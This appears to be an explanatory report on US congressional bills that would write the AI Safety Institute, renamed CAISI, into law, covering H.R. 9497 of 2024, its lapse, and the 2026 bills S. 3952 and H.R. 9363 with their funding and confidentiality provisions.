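The Senate Commerce Committee approved two related bills on the same day (*Executive Session*, 2024). S. 3312, from John Thune (R-SD) and Amy Klobuchar (D-MN), would have created a framework for transparency and risk management in the highest-impact AI systems. The VET AI Act, S. 4769, from John Hickenlooper (D-CO) and Shelley Moore Capito (R-WV), would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for checking that AI systems are trustworthy.

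Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, proposed a separate AI Safety Review Office in S. 5616.

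## Why did the bill lapse, and what became of its text?

The House Science Committee advanced H.R. 9497 in September 2024 with support from both parties and from industry. Speaker Johnson and the other Republican leaders, who controlled the House's schedule, never brought it to a floor vote.

The House Science Committee listed 11 endorsers. Five were AI companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests models. The others were Carnegie Mellon University, a trade group called the Information Technology Industry Council, and four non-profits: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Policy, Humane Intelligence and Seed AI.

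On the day of the markup, the Center for AI Policy urged House leaders to hold votes promptly so that the committee's AI bills could become law that year, leaving Congress free to take up "more ambitious AI policies" in 2025. That argument was unlikely to persuade Republicans who, like Cruz, saw voluntary standards as a first step towards regulation. By the end of the year, trade groups for the largest AI companies were also lobbying for a permanent institute.

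### The last weeks of the 118th Congress

With so little time left, the institute's supporters had a better chance of adding it to a must-pass bill than of winning separate votes in both chambers. The obvious candidate was the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. According to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, lawmakers had hoped to attach the Senate's S. 4178 to such a bill, but it stayed out of the defence bill "amid pushback from a few Senate Republicans", including Cruz. Negotiators on the defence bill usually seek the consent of the senior members of the committee responsible for an outside provision, who in this case included Cruz.

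The same defence bill did give a statutory basis to another AI body, the AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. So Congress was willing to legislate for an AI office that year, at least for one inside an intelligence agency, where the office would be hard to mistake for a future regulator of business.

On 18 December, Cantwell formally reported the Senate institute bill, S. 4178, which made it eligible for a floor vote. Her committee had approved it 20 weeks earlier. The same day, the Congressional Budget Office published its estimate for H.R. 9497. The office found that the bill would not affect direct spending or revenues and would impose no mandates on companies or state governments. It did not estimate how or when NIST would spend the $10 million.

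Neither step suggests that a vote was near. In a table covering ten of the committee's bills, the budget office listed H.R. 9497 as "ordered reported" but two others as "reported", meaning the committee had filed its written report on those two with the House. Three months after the markup, it had apparently not done so for H.R. 9497. The House can pass uncontroversial bills without a report, so the missing report did not prevent a vote, but it looks as if nobody was preparing for one. Both bills lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

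Axios' explanation covers only the Senate bill, so the House's reason for not voting on H.R. 9497 can only be inferred. Cost is an unlikely reason, given the budget office's findings. The CREATE AI Act, the LIFT AI Act, the Workforce for AI Trust Act and the NSF AI Education Act, which came from the same markup, also failed and had to go back to the Science Committee in June 2026. None of them would have established the institute, so hostility to "AI safety" cannot easily explain why they failed. House leaders probably gave the whole package a low priority.

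The election may have further hurt the chances of H.R. 9497 in particular. After 5 November, Republicans knew they would soon control the White House and both chambers, so they had little reason to make a Biden-era office permanent before Trump's officials had decided what to do with it. A House vote would also have achieved little while Senate Republicans were resisting the Senate version of the bill.

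### The institute becomes CAISI

The institute continued after Biden left office, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Administration officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and setting standards, MeriTalk reported. Axios described the change as a move away from AI safety and towards encouraging very fast growth. Lutnick did not need Congress's approval to rename it.

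After the name change, CAISI continued to evaluate models and became the main contact for companies that wanted to test AI or do joint research with the government. One of its reports compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones and examined the possible effects on national security. Obernolte said the office had kept "many of the same functions" under both administrations. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That was the same ceiling as two years earlier.

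By January 2026 the White House supported a statute too. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing that writing CAISI into law was an "important part of the larger AI agenda". He wanted CAISI to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. Obernolte put more weight on evaluating models, which he called essential to "creating a regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators", meaning the agencies that oversee particular industries. That fits awkwardly with the regulatory-use ban in the bill he sponsored, although the ban would have let regulators use the Center's test methods.

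### The new proposals of 2026

The senators acted first. Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on 26 February as S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Young was now the lead sponsor because Republicans had taken the Senate. Only Blackburn and Hickenlooper joined them, so the bill had four sponsors, down from nine.

The new version would establish CAISI under its Trump-era name. The sponsors presented it as consistent with Trump's AI Action Plan and with the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the institute (Senator Todd Young's office, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). They kept the testbeds, prize competitions and international alliances, and suggested prizes for new uses of AI such as detecting fentanyl at the border. The bill still appealed to groups worried about safety. In a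 list of supporters' statements from Young's office (2026), the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised it for creating a consortium on "AI safety best practices".

Obernolte's first text of the year was far larger. On 4 June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Section 102 of the draft, U.S. Congress' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have established CAISI within 60 days and given its director many duties, including red teaming with allied countries, writing guidelines on labelling AI-generated content and comparing American AI with that of foreign competitors.

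The draft would also have given CAISI a role in regulation. Developers of frontier models (defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations) would have had to follow rules on transparency and independent audits, and CAISI would have analysed the audit reports. H.R. 9497 included none of this. The draft would also have overridden many state AI laws, which was far more contentious than establishing a testing office in law.

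Two weeks later, on 18 June, Obernolte introduced a separate bill for the center, H.R. 9363 (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). His co-sponsors were Babin, two other Republicans and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat. On 23 July he introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which sets out audit and transparency rules for developers. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it also came from the June draft. Having separate bills meant that the center's bill could advance without waiting for agreement on how to regulate developers, though Obernolte may have had other reasons for the split.

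### What H.R. 9363 took from H.R. 9497

The committee worked from a replacement text that Obernolte offered at the markup, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Like H.R. 9497, it would add a section 5304 to the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The shared number alone is weak evidence of a link between the two texts, because the relevant part of that act ends at section 5303 and the next section added there would be numbered 5304 anyway.

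The substitute's drafters evidently reused older text without changing the center's name everywhere. The part that creates the center still has the heading "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", which comes from the name of the 2024 Center, although the new one is called the Center for AI Security and Innovation. At the end of the text, an instruction for updating the act's table of contents uses a third name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The drafters also got the title of NIST's head wrong, writing "Standards and Innovation" instead of "Standards and Technology".

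The official long titles of the two bills are also nearly identical. Both bills would establish a center to ensure American leadership in research, development and evaluation of AI systems, but only the 2024 title includes the words "the robustness, resilience, and safety of" before its mention of those systems.

| | H.R. 9497 (2024) | H.R. 9363 (2026 substitute) |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability | Center for AI Security and Innovation |
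| **Deadline** | None | 60 days after enactment |
| **Purpose** | Advance the measurement of AI reliability, robustness, resilience, security and safety; support voluntary standards and public understanding | Measure AI risks, including to national and economic security; help companies and agencies exchange information; maintain US leadership |
| **Evaluations** | Optional | Required, for both American and foreign systems; developers may sign voluntary testing agreements |
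| **Confidentiality** | No clause, but a regulatory-use ban | No publication of a company's information without its consent; exempt from freedom of information requests; regulatory-use ban |
| **Hiring** | Extends NIST's special hiring power to 2029; limit stays at 15 people | Creates a special hiring power for the center; limit of 15 people |
| **Money** | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
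| **Sunset** | Six years | Five years |

The biggest change is to evaluations. Under H.R. 9497 the Center could have chosen not to test any models, but the director of the 2026 center would have to evaluate AI systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries. The newer bill uses an existing list to define those adversaries as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The director would also have to set up a process for voluntary testing agreements with developers. The tests could be classified and would cover risks to national or economic security, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

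The substitute does not use the word "safety", though much of the testing it requires is work the AI Safety Institute did as safety testing. But the new wording narrows the subject. For example, a model that gave dangerous medical advice would have fitted easily within the 2024 bill's purposes. Under the 2026 text, the director would probably have to treat the problem as one of reliability or use a general power to evaluate any "relevant" system.

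The center would also have more influence inside the government. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The Commerce Secretary could study whether to move the center out of NIST or make it a separate agency.

Outside organisations would have a weaker role under the substitute, which has no Consortium. The director would only have to "seek to consult" private bodies such as small businesses, academics and non-profits. The substitute also omits the labour organisations that Casten added in 2024. Unions do not count as non-profits, because the bill limits that term to charities and similar groups under one provision of the tax code. The director could still choose to consult unions.

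### Confidentiality and the regulatory-use ban

The substitute gives developers more protection than H.R. 9497 did. The center could publish its evaluations, but it could not publish a developer's information without the developer's consent. If its testers found that a model could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, they would have to separate that finding from whatever the developer had given them in order to publish it. As in 2024, the text does not explain how to do this when the developer supplied the model itself.

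The protection also covers only entities with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate a "covered" AI system, a term the center would have up to 180 days to define. Until it did, a company could not be certain that it was protected.

The 2026 version rewords the ban on regulatory use. The 2024 ban applied to any "department or agency", which would not normally include a legislature, while the 2026 ban applies to any "Federal, State, local, or Tribal government". A developer might therefore argue that state legislators could not use its information to write a law restricting it, although Congress could always change the ban. The new ban is narrower in one respect, because it covers only regulation of activities "related to such information". Like the 2024 version, it lacks the word "solely", which the 2022 law on cyber incidents uses.

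The substitute drops three of the four prohibitions in H.R. 9497, keeping only the rule that the bill gives the director no power to regulate. The most significant loss may be the clause that protected existing duties to report information to the government. Without that clause, a company that had to report a danger to a regulator could also tell the center about it, then claim that the ban prevented the regulator from acting.

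### Money and the 29–0 vote

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to its *Full Committee Markup*. Three amendments from Democrats passed by voice vote. Bill Foster of Illinois added standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Foushee added research on explaining how models reach their outputs. George Whitesides of California tasked the center with assessing how far AI can carry out AI research by itself. Foushee withdrew a separate amendment on assessing AI's risks to children.

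Funding was again in dispute, but this time the bill's sponsor, Obernolte, wanted more. He called $20 million a year "insufficient" for the center's many duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, ten times the ceiling on CAISI's funding for that year. He then withdrew the amendment. Roll Call quoted him as saying that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required", and that members would have a better idea once the bill was ready for the floor. Babin favoured an increase but did not want the amount to "undermine future progress on the bill".

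The $20 million annual authorization was already a clear improvement on the one-year sum in H.R. 9497, since it would cover six fiscal years and total $120 million. But if the bill became law in December 2026, the center's section would end in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year with authorized funding.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 technical experts. The limit applies to everyone appointed "under this subsection", which also covers the appointment of the center's ordinary staff. Read literally, it could hold the center to 15 appointees in all, about half the number who worked at the institute in January 2025. The drafters probably meant it to apply only to the experts.

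### Where the bills stood in December 2026

H.R. 9363 does not appear to have advanced since the committee's vote. S. 3952 was still before the Senate Commerce Committee at the end of August, when the bill tracker Modern Action listed the bill's latest action as an order for a "star print", a corrected reprint. Cruz had become the committee's chairman, so he could decide whether the committee considered the bill.

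Supporters could try the defence bill again. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. In the Senate, only the Armed Services Committee had approved a version by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). ASA, a trade association, predicted in its summary, *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, that the two chambers would not vote on a compromise until after the November elections. No provision on CAISI has been found in either version, but negotiators could still add one.

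They have little time, because the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 and unfinished bills lapse with it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills, but the Senate version would no longer have to get through a committee chaired by Cruz.
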